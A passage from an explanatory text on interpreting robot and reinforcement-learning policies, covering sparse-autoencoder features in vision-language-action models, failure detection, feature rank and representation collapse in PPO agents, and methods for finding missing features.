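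Interventions supported most of the names. In OpenVLA, fixing one feature at a high value made the arm move in the named direction in at least 92% of steps for 12 of 14 movements, compared with at most 25% before the intervention. In π0.5, the arm moved along the named axis but in the opposite direction.

A failure detector that used the named features reached an AUC of 0.991 on π0.5 in simulation, compared with 0.988 for one that used all the activations, and the share of successful episodes with a false alarm fell from 6% to 3%. On a real robot, the AUC was only 0.70 for one task and 0.60 for another, which is not clearly better than chance. Explaining failures was harder than detecting them. A language model given the record of active features identified the right type of failure in 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases.

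The autoencoder needs no labels, but Ahmed and colleagues still name its features from a list fixed in advance, and their monitor ignores features without a name. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly scores features of an agent in a rule-based game against human-defined concepts, such as the shape it selects. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares each feature's activity in successful episodes and in different kinds of failure, so people only have to label the outcomes.

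If the policy's encoder has discarded information about the closed door, a sparse autoencoder's dictionary will contain no direction for it. The dictionary also cannot show whether the policy relies on an object or its location if the object always stood in the same place during training, because the same feature will respond to both.

### Feature rank and collapse

The most general sign of missing features is a latent state that hardly varies. McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*, plotted the activations of a robot policy trained on camera images to pick up an object. When the object's location varied between episodes, the policy came to map every image to the same point and never learned the task.

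Feature rank measures less extreme cases. Record the activations of the last hidden layer in N situations and put them in a matrix with one row per situation. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … of this matrix measure how strongly the activations extend in each of a set of perpendicular directions. The feature rank is the smallest k for which

(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) > 0.99

If the singular values are 10, 3, 2 and 0.5, their squares are 100, 9, 4 and 0.25. The first two make up 96.2% of the total and the first three 99.8%, so the rank is 3. A feature carried only by the fourth direction could disappear without changing the rank.

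Rank also cannot show which distinctions a network has lost. The table gives the activations of two invented networks for the parcel robot.

| Situation | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Left corridor, door open | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Left corridor, door closed | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Right corridor, door open | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Right corridor, door closed | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

Network A is missing the door feature, and network B is missing the corridor feature. Both matrices have singular values √2 and √2, so both have rank 2. If a network produced (1, 0) in every situation, its matrix would have rank 1, and the robot could not distinguish situations by either the door or the corridor.

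*No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele et al., 2024) tracked the rank of PPO agents' internal representations during training. The actor's rank declined in five of six Atari games and in seven of eight experiments with simulated robots. In some cases the rank collapsed, and so did the agent's performance. Nearly all the units in the last hidden layer had stopped responding, so the actor gave the same, almost uniform action probabilities in every state. An engineer who monitored only the randomness of the actions might have mistaken this for healthy exploration.

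The critic's rank could still be high when the actor collapsed, so researchers have to measure the actor separately. The collapsed networks had also lost much of their ability to learn and did not recover with further training.

PPO normally limits how far an update can change the action probabilities. Moalla and colleagues explain that this limit fails when different states have nearly parallel activation vectors, because an update for one state then also changes the probabilities in others. When they added a penalty on changes to the activations between updates, the rank of the activations rose and performance stopped collapsing in two Atari games.

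A low rank can be harmless, since the optimal actor on the assembly line needs only two latent states. Moalla and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say when useful simplification becomes harmful loss. In their Atari games, the harm seemed to start when the rank fell below ten, but this threshold may not apply to tasks with fewer actions.

### Choosing a method and finding a name

| Method | Labels needed | Access needed | Fault detected | Known false alarms |
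|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambda discrepancy | None beyond reward | Episodes and two critics | Missing history that affects expected reward | History that only the critic needs; critics still learning |
| Markov violation score | None | Recorded observations and actions | Observations that omit useful history | History that predicts only irrelevant details |
| Smallest adjustment to reward | None | Expert demonstrations | Information the expert had but the record lacks | Expert mistakes and habits |
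| Contrast-consistent search | None, but paired viewpoints | Activations | None directly; finds a candidate for a feature such as value | Other features with the same symmetry |
| Sparse autoencoder | None for training; concepts or outcomes for interpretation | Activations from many episodes | Memorised scenes; unusual activity before a failure | General features that are rare in the data |
| Feature rank | None | Last hidden layer | Broad loss of distinctions | Tasks that need few distinctions |

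After an alarm, an auditor can look for moments with nearly the same latent state in which the same action leads to different rewards. In the corridor example, these are the visits to the junction where the agent went up. The auditor sorts them by reward and watches the recordings. Every rewarded episode began on a blue square and every unrewarded one on a red square. The start colour is therefore a candidate for the missing feature, and a supervised probe can test for it.

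In Parity Check, the result of the same comparison would be less obvious, because red and blue starts are equally common among the rewarded episodes. The auditor would have to notice that the combination of two colours matters. Recordings from a real robot differ in many details, and they may not show the one that matters.
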